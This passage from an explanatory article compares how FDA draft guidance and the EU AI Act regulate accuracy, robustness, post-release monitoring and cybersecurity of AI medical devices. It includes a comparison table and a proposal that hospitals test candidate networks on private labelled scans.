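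The draft also covers performance after release. MedTech Dive quotes Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, on the risk that models become less accurate over time. If safe use depends on the hospital monitoring the device, the company should explain how in the labelling, with methods such as the control charts described earlier. Manufacturers must separately report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused.

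US device law is firmer than the draft on attacks, because Section 524B requires makers of connected devices to address cybersecurity. Blue Goat Cyber, a security consultancy, includes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, among the AI threats that companies should assess. The FDA is still gathering views on devices that generate text or other content, and in August it published a discussion paper on how to assess their risks before and after release (FDA, 2026).

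### European rules

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and cybersecure throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. They must also take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model fail, which the article calls adversarial examples. The article mentions backups and other redundancy as ways to achieve robustness.

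Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, attack budget or required test. A company that ran a weak attack and one that ran a strong adaptive attack could both say they had addressed adversarial examples. The article gives providers a reason to write down a threat model, but the quality of the test will depend on technical standards and reviewers.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), this year's amendment applies them from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment. The original date for products with their own safety laws was 2 August 2027.

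Device makers had hoped for an exemption, but after the political agreement in May 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing concluded that AI-enabled medical devices do fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, also says that companies will have to follow the AI Act and device law in parallel. This could still change, because a separate European Commission proposal would move medical devices to a different part of the Act, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The high-risk requirements, including Article 15, would then no longer apply to them directly.

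The table compares the two systems on each condition. The European column includes other articles of the AI Act and existing device law.

| Condition | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Claim fixed in advance | Draft recommends criteria set before the study | AI Act requires metrics and thresholds set before testing (Article 9), from 2028 |
| Unseen test data | Draft recommends data kept from developers, generally from other sites | AI Act requires representative test data (Article 10), from 2028, but not data from other sites |
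| Independent evaluator | Agency reviews the company's evidence | Approved outside body reviews the company's evidence for most diagnostic software |
| All failures reported | Draft recommends justifying exclusions; law requires reports of deaths and serious injuries | Device law requires reports of serious incidents |
| Frozen version | Draft recommends disclosing differences from the tested version; companies can agree planned changes in advance | AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change (Article 43), from 2028, unless the provider planned it in the original one |
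| Stated threat model | Law requires cybersecurity for connected devices | AI Act requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate (Article 15), from 2028 |

Neither system requires an outsider to test the network on scans the company has never seen. A hospital can make such a test a condition of purchase. It could keep a few thousand of its own labelled scans private, run each candidate network on them once, and publish the results for every network it tried. Labelling the scans would be expensive, and each later comparison on the same scans would be a little less informative, so hospitals would do better to share the cost and add new scans every year.
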